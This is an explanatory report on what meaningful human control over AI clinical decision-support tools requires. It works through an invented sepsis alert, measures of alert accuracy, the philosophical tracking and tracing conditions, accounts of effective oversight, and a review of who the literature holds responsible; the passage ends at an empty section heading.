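# Meaningful human control over AI clinical decision-support systems

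## Decision-support tools that learn from data, and why control is in question

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a doctor, nurse or other clinician information about a particular patient while they are deciding on that patient's care. The information may be a warning, an estimate of risk, a suggested diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Hospitals have used such software for decades. A growing share of it now learns from data. It applies patterns that a computer extracted from the records of earlier patients, rather than rules that experts wrote.

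The software produces a recommendation, and the clinician accepts or rejects it and answers for the result. The clinician formally makes the final decision but may not really be deciding, because it is possible to approve a recommendation without the time or knowledge to judge it. Ethicists and policy writers use the term "meaningful human control" for control strong enough that people, not the software, steer the relevant decisions and can answer for them.

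### A sepsis alert, step by step

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction of the body to an infection. Patients who get fluids and antibiotics early die less often, so hospitals have reason to want an early warning. In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a hip operation. Her electronic health record holds her age, pulse, temperature, blood results and drugs. Every fifteen minutes, software uses these data to compute a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. At two in the morning, her pulse has risen to 104, the laboratory has just reported a high white cell count, and her score goes from 18 to 41. The hospital has set its alert threshold at 30, so a box opens on the night doctor's screen with the words "High sepsis risk", the number 41 and two buttons. One button opens a ready-made set of orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, and the other dismisses the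 message.

If the doctor dismisses it or orders something else, that is an override, meaning a clinician's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Before the box appeared, a developer chose which data to use, and somebody at the hospital chose 30.

The invented alert resembles a real product, the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems sells with its market-leading record software. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Its score also runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 41 does not mean a 41% chance of sepsis. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so with those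 thresholds a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta.

### Fixed rules, trained models and language-model assistants

Older sepsis screens use fixed rules. They count abnormal signs, such as a fast pulse or a high temperature, and warn when enough are present. A clinician can read such a rule and disagree with a specific part of it.

Developers fit a trained prediction model to past patients whose outcomes they already know, and the fitting sets the weight of each item of data. Epic's current model is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay from the University of Tübingen, argues that the correlations these models find may be ones that medicine has never identified or has hardly used, which is why they might improve care and also why a physician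 will struggle to check them.

Clinicians can type a question or a case history into a language-model assistant in ordinary words and get a prose answer. In *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) review the tool of that name for medical librarians. It accepts clinical questions and patient details and returns an answer with references. Because it has no score, threshold or single task, nobody can state one error rate for it as they can for a sepsis alert.

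In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive models built into the health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used the models to predict risks for inpatients, and fewer than half used them to recommend treatments. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, whether inside or outside the record. This is probably not a decline, because the 2024 figure leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 figure counts them as non-users.

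Generative AI, which includes language models, spread much faster. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report that 31.5% of hospitals used such integrated tools in 2024. For 2025, Richwine and colleagues report 61% for integrated tools, which is the closer comparison, and 77% for generative AI overall. Much of this use is clerical. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, is software that drafts the clinical note from a recording of the visit. Risk prediction for inpatients was used by 70% of hospitals, and 54% ticked "clinical decision support", which could mean either kind of AI. The sepsis alert is therefore still a fair example of what hospitals install for their clinicians.

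Clinicians also use AI tools that they choose themselves. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US physicians surveyed by the company Doximity said they use AI daily, increasingly for clinical questions. Doximity sells its own assistant, so the figure needs some caution. *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* (Rai) describes a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, in which 49% reported any use of AI at work. Among those users, 56% frequently or always used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 34% used tools made for clinical work that often. Only 19% of the American respondents called AI tools trustworthy. A hospital committee may spend months on a sepsis threshold without knowing that doctors are using chatbots on their phones.

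Some language models are built into the patient record system. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, published in 2026, covers one that ran in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics between July and September 2024. Physicians who later reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). They also found 67 such recommendations in the final notes, although the clinicians writing those notes could have left them out. In 118 encounters, however, the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. The reviewers based these judgements on the records and did not measure what happened to patients.

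### How to measure an alert

Suppose the invented alert runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 120 | 144 |
| No alert | 16 | 840 | 856 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert fires, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not fire, here 840 of 960, or 87.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 24 of 144, or about 17%, so five of every six alerts are false. The night doctor is mostly concerned with this last measure.

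The positive predictive value is low largely because sepsis is rare. If 400 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 240 true alerts and 75 false ones, raising the value to 76%.

All three measures depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the alert catches more cases of sepsis but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The 40 patients with sepsis and the 960 without it form 38,400 such pairs. If the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 33,024 of them, and there are no ties, the AUC is 0.86. Random ranking would give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

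These numbers are close to real ones. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's model silently on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. Sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6%, positive predictive value 14.5% and AUC 0.86. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that had each tuned the model to their own patients, and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 and positive predictive values from 13% to 26%.

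But those figures use only one score per hospital stay, either the first or the highest, whereas a doctor sees the scores as they come. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Their hospitals had not tuned the model, which would probably help. Even so, Wong and colleagues calculate that their sites would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next twelve hours, and a model can perform this way even if its brochure correctly reports an AUC of 0.86.

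### A phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons

The demand for "meaningful" human control arose over autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 called for an obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" meant control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

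The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than agreement on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, pointed out that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over a weapon system and another control over some of its functions. The same ambiguity exists in hospitals. A hospital that can switch off its sepsis model has control over the model, but that doesn't mean the doctor on the night shift has control over what happens to a particular patient.

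Philosophers then tried to define this control. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, trace the idea to Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who argued that a person's presence in the process is not enough because it doesn't settle what that person knows or can do. They proposed two conditions instead, tracking and tracing. Writers on medicine borrowed the phrase from them. In 2020 Braun, Hummel and colleagues applied it to decision support in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, and called it attractive but "somewhat fuzzy". The concept remained vague, and 28 of the 42 health-related texts from 2016 to 2021 that Hille and colleagues collected gave it only a paragraph or two.

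The problem of control is also different in medicine. Hille and colleagues stress that many people act on one patient, often with very uncertain knowledge of the consequences. In the sepsis case, a surgeon, a night doctor, nurses and a laboratory are all involved, and none of them can be sure at two in the morning whether there is an infection. Doing nothing can also harm the patient, whereas a human veto over a weapon works largely by preventing harm. A doctor who vetoes a correct sepsis alert may lose the patient, and one who follows a false alert gives unnecessary antibiotics.

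The patient also has preferences, which have no counterpart in the targeting of a weapon. The woman may have told her family that she wants no more intensive treatment, but her pulse and white cell count don't show that. Braun and colleagues therefore want clinicians and patients to deliberate together on any risk and uncertainty that remain after the software produces its output.

In the Tübingen essay, a physician's freedom to decide is only a means of serving the patient's health and wishes. On this account, anything that serves the patient better may rightly limit that freedom, including software that does better than the clinician. The case for clinician control then rests on the present limits of the tools. Sepsis alerts, for example, have a positive predictive value near 15%, so somebody has to sort the true alerts from the false ones.

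### The last click

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must act or approve before an output takes effect. The term applies no matter how carefully the person does so. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body, calls the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined" in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. The concept still matters because, as AMIA also notes, people generally regard a tool as lower-risk when a clinician stands between its output and the patient.

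The night doctor is in the loop in the sense that no antibiotic reaches the woman without the doctor's click. The Tübingen essay names three things a physician needs to make a real decision: sufficient information about the tool and its output, the competence to fit that output into clinical judgement, and enough freedom to deviate from it when there is good reason. The doctor also needs time, which may run short first.

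Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, including reading the chart, walking to the bed and examining the patient. At six alerts per true case, the doctor needs an hour of checks to find each patient with sepsis. At the 21 to 35 alerts that Wong and colleagues calculated, it takes three and a half to nearly six hours. A doctor on a night shift doesn't have that much time, so the check becomes a glance. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after one has fired. In their simulation, this substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that with eight hours of muting, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. This was probably because an early false alarm silenced the later alert that mattered.

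The doctor also lacks information. The box shows a score of 41 without reasons, so the doctor cannot tell whether the pulse, the white cell count or something else raised it. Pulse and white cell count can both rise after an operation without any infection. The box also does not show how accurate the alert has been in patients like this one. Tuttle and colleagues broke down the results for Epic's model by age and found a specificity of 67.8% in patients over 69, compared with 87.6% overall. At that specificity, nearly one in three patients over 69 without sepsis would set off the alarm. A doctor who knew this might interpret the 41 differently.

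It may be sensible to look at the wound and take her temperature again in an hour, but the screen has only two buttons, accept and dismiss. Suppose the hospital also requires a written reason for every dismissal but not for an acceptance. Accepting then takes one click, while dismissing takes a paragraph and could lead to a lawsuit if she does turn out to have sepsis. Braun and colleagues had this sort of pressure in mind when they asked under what conditions clinicians can still decide against a system's output once a hospital has installed it.

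A doctor in this position may start to accept alerts even when the patient looks well. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A doctor can just as easily get into the opposite habit of dismissing every alert unread. That doctor will be right five times out of six but will miss every patient the alert could have saved. Both doctors make the final decision, so an audit that checked only whether a human had approved each order would pass them both.

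AMIA proposes recognising four loops instead of treating the click as the only one. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to shape the tool; in the clinical loop, someone accepts, modifies or overrides the output; in the governance loop, an institution decides what to deploy and on what evidence; and in the learning loop, someone monitors performance and manages updates. The threshold of 30 is a governance decision, as is the number of buttons, at least in part, and the night doctor can change neither during a shift.

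## What makes human control meaningful

A doctor who accepts every sepsis alert, or dismisses every one, is in the loop but has little control. To explain what is missing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned to the older philosophical question of when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them.

### Guidance control

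Their answer builds on a 1998 theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for their actions even if genes, upbringing and circumstances caused those actions. In their theory, responsibility depends on whether the person has "guidance control", which means that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own.

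A process responds to reasons if the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a fair range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street, know that they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond very well to reasons, but they are somebody else's reasons, so the person doesn't own the process. To own a process, people must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random, so they are still responsible for the decision.

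Fischer and Ravizza had in mind a process within one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines, other people and rules. In the sepsis case, it runs from the software that computes the score of 41, through the threshold of 30 and the doctor's click, to the nurse who hangs the antibiotic. Compatibilists don't tie responsibility to a special human power outside the chain of causes, so handing part of this process to software need not remove anyone's responsibility.

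This also explains why a person's presence in the loop is not enough. They can influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more. Causal influence is not enough either. The night doctor's click starts the antibiotic, but a doctor who is too exhausted to think, or who takes a score of 41 for a 41% chance of sepsis, causes the treatment without properly controlling it. Similarly, some kinds of legal liability require only that a person caused the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

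Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base two necessary conditions for meaningful human control on the two parts of guidance control. The tracking condition is based on responsiveness to reasons, and the tracing condition is based on ownership.

### Tracking: would the treatment change if the reasons did?

An arrangement of people and software meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick argued that a true and well-founded belief can still be a lucky one, and that to know something, a person's belief must follow the facts as they vary. Applied to a method for detecting sepsis, this gives two conditionals:

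- If the patient did not have sepsis, the method would not indicate sepsis.
- If the patient did have sepsis, the method would indicate it.

The word "would" extends the test to patients the method hasn't been used on yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. Someone then noticed that it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

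Specificity and sensitivity are rough measures of how often the two conditionals hold, at least among the patients a hospital has tested. For the invented alert, the conditionals fail for 12.5% of patients without sepsis and 40% of patients with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tools may be probabilistic and that someone has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability, but they don't propose one. The alert alone tracks sepsis rather badly, but the condition applies to the whole arrangement. A doctor who examines each patient can identify the 120 false alerts, and nurses who keep watching the patients without an alert may find some of the 16 missed cases.

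In a version that passes, the hospital has named the reasons that count: treating infection early, avoiding needless antibiotics and respecting the patient's wishes. These can then be varied one at a time.

1. The woman has a fast pulse but no infection. The alert fires anyway. The doctor has ten minutes to examine her, finds a clean wound and a good deal of pain, treats the pain and takes her temperature again in an hour.
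2. She has an infection. The doctor finds the wound red and swollen and orders cultures and antibiotics.
3. She has an infection and has declined intensive treatment. Her record shows this beside the score, so the doctor talks to her before ordering anything.

The care differs each time because the reasons for it differ. This doesn't require the software to have a moral sense, because the doctor and the record supply what it lacks.

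In a version that fails, the developers trained the model on records in which doctors had often ordered blood cultures before the diagnosis, and the model weights those orders heavily. The patient's score now rises because somebody is worried about her, much as the classifier responded to snow. This model could look accurate on old records, but on the ward it would miss the septic patients nobody is worried about yet, whom the alert is meant to catch. If nurses also start the ready-made orders whenever a score passes 30, and the doctor has one minute to object, a clean wound or a refusal of treatment would make no difference to what the patient gets.

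A system can be kept under control by changing how or where it is used, as well as by improving its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly can remain under control if it has a separate lane. Similarly, a hospital could switch off an AI alert for patients who have chosen comfort care only.

The condition requires the relevant reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they are. They could belong to a designer, a manager or a legislator as well as to the user, and they can be bad reasons. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and gets the unlawful result they wanted, has the weapon under meaningful control. Control in this sense is necessary for a good system but does not guarantee one. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) apply the account to medicine in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition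 for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*. They want the system to respond to the reasons of ideally all the relevant people, including patients. It cannot do this if clinicians or designers disregard what patients know about their own illness.

### Tracing and the responsibility gap

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been in no state to control the car. The driver is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen this idea from one person at two times to many people around one system. Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in design or use who

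- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects. In a version of the sepsis alert that meets this condition, the physician who heads the hospital's sepsis committee has tested the alert on the hospital's own patients and knows that it gives more false alarms for older patients. She chose the threshold of 30 with that in mind, and she accepts that a family may ask her to explain a missed case.

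In a version of this case where control fails, the vendor's engineers know that the score isn't a probability and that it performs poorly in older patients, but they regard treatment as the clinicians' business. The night doctor knows who will have to answer for the woman's care, but reads a score of 41 as a 41% probability because nobody has explained the score. No one person both understands the score and feels responsible for her care. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern with programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

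A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004, writing about learning machines. People usually discuss it as a matter of blame, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe two further losses in medicine, which can occur even when no one is harmed. A doctor who has lost control of the tool may be unable to justify a decision to the patient, and may be less able to meet the standards of the profession.

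A requirement of "at least one person" is easy to meet. The head of the sepsis committee can satisfy it while off duty, even if every doctor on the night shift misreads the score. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio write "at least one but ideally more", which is an improvement, but a hospital could still meet the minimum by naming one well-informed person. The requirement to train the night doctors would therefore have to come from tracking, because an arrangement in which they misread the score will not respond well to the patient.

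### Attempts to make the account usable

An engineer or a hospital committee can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, looked for properties that a design team could work on. The thirteen researchers at Delft University of Technology, from fields including engineering, philosophy and design, collected ideas and grouped them into four properties. Their examples were automated cars and software that scores job interviews. This report adds the applications to the sepsis alert below.

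Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add an explicit **moral operating domain**, meaning the situations in which a system *ought* to operate. For the alert, the hospital would write down which patients it should run for, and that its purpose is to prompt an examination, not replace one.

People and software need **compatible representations** of the task and of each other's limits. Their representations are incompatible if, for example, a doctor believes the model's score accounts for a patient's recent operation but the model has no input for it.

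**Ability, authority and responsibility in proportion.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A doctor on a night shift may have the authority to dismiss an AI system's alert, but a doctor who has one minute and is shown no reasons for the alert has little ability to judge it. The hospital should either give the doctor more time and information or expect less of the doctor. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the software's list.

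**Explicit links to human decisions.** People who make a morally important choice should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone reviewing an outcome should be able to find the choices that led to it. A log would have to record who chose the value 30, when and why. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this is more demanding than the original tracing condition, but they think tracing is impossible to inspect without it.

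They consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient, and matters of degree. A hospital that improves one of them gains more control but does not learn whether it has enough.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tried to unify the many versions of the idea. He reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with five related concepts, and derived principles and a general framework from the comparison. One principle distinguishes proximal from distal control. Proximal control is close to the action in time and place, like the doctor's decision at the bedside. People such as designers and regulators exercise distal control from further away and over longer periods, including after a system goes into use. In the alert example, a committee that changes the threshold after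 a bad month exercises distal control, and a doctor who learns from experience which alerts to doubt gets better at proximal control.

Calvert found no framework for applying the concept explicitly in healthcare, and he says this is because a support system always has a clear human controller. That may be true on paper. But the night doctor with one minute and two buttons is also a clear human controller in this sense, and cases like this led people to ask for *meaningful* control.

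### Accounts that start from the person at the screen

Tracking and tracing are conditions on a whole arrangement. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start instead from the individual who supervises the system. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms and take its main aim to be reducing risk. On their definition, a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has all of the following:

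- Causal power. The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A dismiss button that doesn't stop the orders would be a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access. The person knows enough about the situation, the system and the possible interventions to recognise a risk and act on it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- Self-control. The person can decide on any available course and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that attention drifts.
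- Fitting intentions. The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and their oversight is effective if they also have fitting intentions. They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, two of which apply closely to the night doctor. The first is role conflict, because a clinician normally uses the tool to make decisions and is also supposed to supervise it. The second is accountability, which can backfire, as with the requirement to give a written reason for every dismissal.

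Salloch and Eriksen (2024) argue in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* that the demand for a human in the loop leaves the human's task unspecified. Ethical guidelines usually list principles such as beneficence and autonomy and tell clinicians to "weigh" or "balance" them, but weighing is a metaphor that doesn't show how to reason. Salloch and Eriksen draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers". They conclude that the clinician should interpret the AI system's output with the patient, who has her own knowledge to contribute, and use practical judgement to integrate the principles rather than trade one off against another.

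For the night doctor, this could mean waking the woman and telling her that the alert has fired. She may know that her painkiller wore off an hour ago, which isn't in the data and would explain her pulse. If she dreads another infusion, the doctor might look for a safe plan she would accept, such as a blood test now and a second examination at 3 a.m., before concluding that safety and her wishes conflict. This has limits, since sepsis can leave a patient too confused to reason with. Salloch and Eriksen also want institutions to help clinicians pass their judgement back to the people who shape the tool.

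### A hospital that rewards agreement

A hypothetical hospital has done nearly everything right. Its night doctor is attentive and rested, has ten minutes for each alert, and knows that about five in six alerts are false. But the hospital pays a yearly bonus to doctors who accept at least 90% of their alerts.

If this doctor handled all 144 alerts in the earlier table, they would have to accept 130 to earn the bonus. Only 24 of the alerts are correct, so even if the doctor recognised every true case, they would have to treat at least 106 patients who don't have sepsis.

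None of these authors discusses such a case. Applied to it, their definitions give roughly these verdicts:

| Account | Doctor follows the examination and loses the bonus | Doctor follows the target and earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Met for these patients, doubtful for the hospital | Not met, if the patients' interests are the relevant reasons |
| Tracing | Met | Met |
| Four properties | Largely met | Alert used outside its proper domain |
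| Sterz and colleagues | Oversight effective | Oversight ineffective, doctor morally responsible |
| Salloch and Eriksen | Good judgement, but the hospital discourages it | Judgement gives way to the target |

The problem can still occur when the tracing condition is met, because with or without a bonus, the doctor understands the tool and knows who will be held responsible for the treatment.

Sterz and colleagues' definition does count this as a failure of oversight, but attributes the failure to the doctor. It distinguishes pseudo-options from merely unattractive ones, so dismissing an alert is still a real option. The doctor therefore has causal power, as well as knowledge and self-control, and lacks only fitting intentions. That makes a doctor who gives in morally responsible for the needless antibiotics. The hospital is among the hindering factors, and its managers may share the responsibility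 if they too had power, knowledge and self-control. If the doctor resists, however, the definition counts the doctor as an effective overseer and identifies no problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that builds on the same four conditions, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that more motivating work could help, but a better interface would do little to counter a bonus.

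Tracking comes closest to identifying what is wrong with the arrangement, because it considers what would happen in other circumstances. This doctor gives up the money, but another might not, and a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on a doctor's willingness to do so. Applying the test, however, requires first deciding whose reasons count. If the managers' wish for agreement were the relevant reason, a hospital that got its 90% acceptance rate would be fully in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence and say that people can disagree about tracking because they disagree about values. In medicine, the patient's health and wishes should count for more than an acceptance rate, but the argument for that has to come from medical ethics, not from the definition of tracking.

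By Salloch and Eriksen's account, even the hospital whose doctors all resist the bonus would probably fall short. A doctor could not offer the bonus as a reason to the woman, as a partner in deciding on her care. The bonus also makes each override a missed target, when the override could have helped the hospital discover that its alert was wrong.

The accounts therefore disagree on whether one conscientious person is enough. A hospital that wants to know whether its night doctors are in control would do best to use tracking together with the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, because a good doctor's work can hide flaws in the arrangement, and a doctor can be careless even when the arrangement is sound.

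### Too vague, and impossible to verify?

Critics have called the concept vague since the weapons debate. Calvert quotes the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who wrote that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the context in which people must apply them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still vague and contested in law. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in the philosophical version of the concept.

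Sterz and colleagues reply that words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because different uses need different amounts of knowledge and power. For example, a doctor reviewing a scan over an afternoon has different needs from one answering an alert at night. The reply is fair up to a point, since laws also use words such as "reasonable", and courts decide what they mean case by case. But Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough, so a hospital can't tell from their account whether four minutes per alert is sufficient. The accounts are therefore more useful for finding what is missing from human control than for certifying that the control is complete.

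Verification is the harder problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. This tracking condition depends on what the system would do if those reasons changed, which a log of past alerts doesn't show. The log also doesn't record doctors' intentions, so the entry is the same whether a doctor accepted an alert after careful thought or to earn a bonus.

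The engineer Mary Cummings proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", because human supervisors make mistakes when they work with automation and machines outperform people at some tasks. Systems would be tested and certified for the tasks they do better. Calvert answers that certification is itself a form of distal human control, and that the certifier is one of the people to whom responsibility can be traced. He adds that engineers have no established methods for rigorously testing such systems for both wrong actions and failures to act when needed.

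How reliable a certificate is also depends on how the system was tested. Epic's sepsis model, for example, looked much better when tested on one score per hospital stay than when tested hour by hour.

Experiments can partly answer the question of what a system and its users would do if circumstances changed. A tester can change one fact in a copied record and see whether the system's score changes, or give doctors a wrong recommendation in a simulated case and see whether they reject it. For automated cars, Calvert and colleagues have proposed a tracing score that rates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Hospitals would need their own audit methods, and these tests will not settle which reasons a system ought to track.

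### Responsible without control, or responsible for securing it?

On the views described so far, responsibility requires control. Sterz and colleagues state that a person who lacks causal power, knowledge or self-control in some matter is not morally responsible for it. On this account, a night doctor with ten seconds to decide, only a number to go on and no training would not be morally to blame for missing a case of sepsis, even if a court found the doctor liable.

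That seems to give clinicians an excuse, because the less they understand about a tool, the less they have to answer for. Van den Hoven responds with an argument about pilots. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems, which pilots normally obey but can override. Before taking on the job, a pilot is supposed to check whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If the pilot could have checked but didn't, and the system later leaves no way to avoid a collision, responsibility traces back to the missed check, just as a drunk driver's traces back to the first drink. Users have what he calls a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure they will be able to carry out their other duties.

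For clinicians, this would involve asking what a score means before relying on it, and reporting when a shift leaves no time for a ten-minute check. The pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may pass back to them if the pilot is not to blame for lacking control. Designers have a duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult. A vendor that refuses to reveal how its alert performs in older patients would breach that duty.

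A duty to secure control is therefore compatible with the view that responsibility needs control, because people have that duty only so far as they have the power and knowledge to fulfil it. A senior physician who sits on the committee that buys the alert has plenty of both. A junior doctor in the second week of a rotation can ask questions and report problems, but cannot change the threshold, add a third button or hire another doctor for the night. If responsibility should not exceed authority, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue, the junior doctor's duty extends little further than asking those questions and reporting those problems.

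Taking away people's choice may also make them less willing to accept responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured feelings about a drone crash, and doctors may react differently because of their training and professional duties. But tracing requires someone who accepts responsibility for the system's effects, and fewer doctors may do so if their hospital gives them only a formal choice.

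## Who controls the system: developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients

A junior doctor using a decision-support system works with a threshold and a screen design that other people chose. Braun and colleagues asked what the people involved with such a system should be able to control, and their answer covers the law, the data and the clinician's authority.

One proposal is to make a person legally accountable for decisions that involve AI decision-support software. Ways to arrange this include strict liability (someone pays for the harm whether or not they were at fault), compulsory insurance, and a rule that a person must be in the loop and answer for the decision. The proposal also includes certification of tools and developers, so that a hospital has something to check before it switches a tool on.

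They also want patients to have a say in who uses their data and for what purpose. Hille and colleagues quote their suggestion that patients become "comanagers of their data".

Clinical authority means that the clinician decides when to follow the software and when to override it. Braun and colleagues expect this to get harder once a hospital has installed a tool, because doctors may have to justify departing from it but not following it. They think this unequal demand could be acceptable if there is sound evidence that following the tool serves the patient better. They also object to calling an override a deviation, because the word implies that there was one correct course.

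These forms of control belong to different people and can conflict. If the woman on the surgical ward refuses to let the hospital feed her record to the sepsis model, the night doctor gets no score to accept or reject. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also object that Braun and colleagues give a hospital no concrete way to find out whether its clinicians are in control of a particular tool.

### Whom the literature puts in charge

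Hille and colleagues' review shows how little other writers had settled. The reviewers searched five databases for health-related texts with the exact phrase "meaningful human control", up to 27 September 2021, and added a published collection of AI ethics guidelines. From 583 database records and 84 guidelines, they kept 42 texts. They marked 168 passages that used the phrase and labelled each by who was supposed to do what.

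| Task | People or bodies named most often (number of labels) |
|---|---|
| Making control possible | Designers 19, legislators 6, researchers 4 |
| Exercising control | Clinicians 25, patients 5, designers 4 |
| Checking that control exists | Executive authorities 2 |

The numbers are counts of labels on passages, so one long text can contribute several. "Clinicians" covers all medical professionals, so the table doesn't show whether anyone meant nurses specifically.

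Most of the 168 passages that Hille and colleagues examined name nobody. On each of the nine points they looked for, they labelled between 103 and 161 passages "unspecified". Of the two mentions of an executive authority as evaluator, one is about autonomous weapons and the other is about regulating automated systems in general, so both have limited relevance to hospital wards.

Across the 42 texts, 59 passages endorsed meaningful human control as a guiding principle and 6 criticised it. One of the critical passages argued that a surgical robot might have to act without human control in some emergencies, for the patient's own good. Only 8 of the texts mentioned the tracking and tracing conditions.

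The review searched for one exact phrase, so it missed work that discussed the same problem as "oversight" or "supervision", and it ended before hospitals began to install language-model assistants. It is good evidence that people were using the phrase loosely in 2021, but weaker evidence of how well anyone understood the problem.

### Six people and one alert

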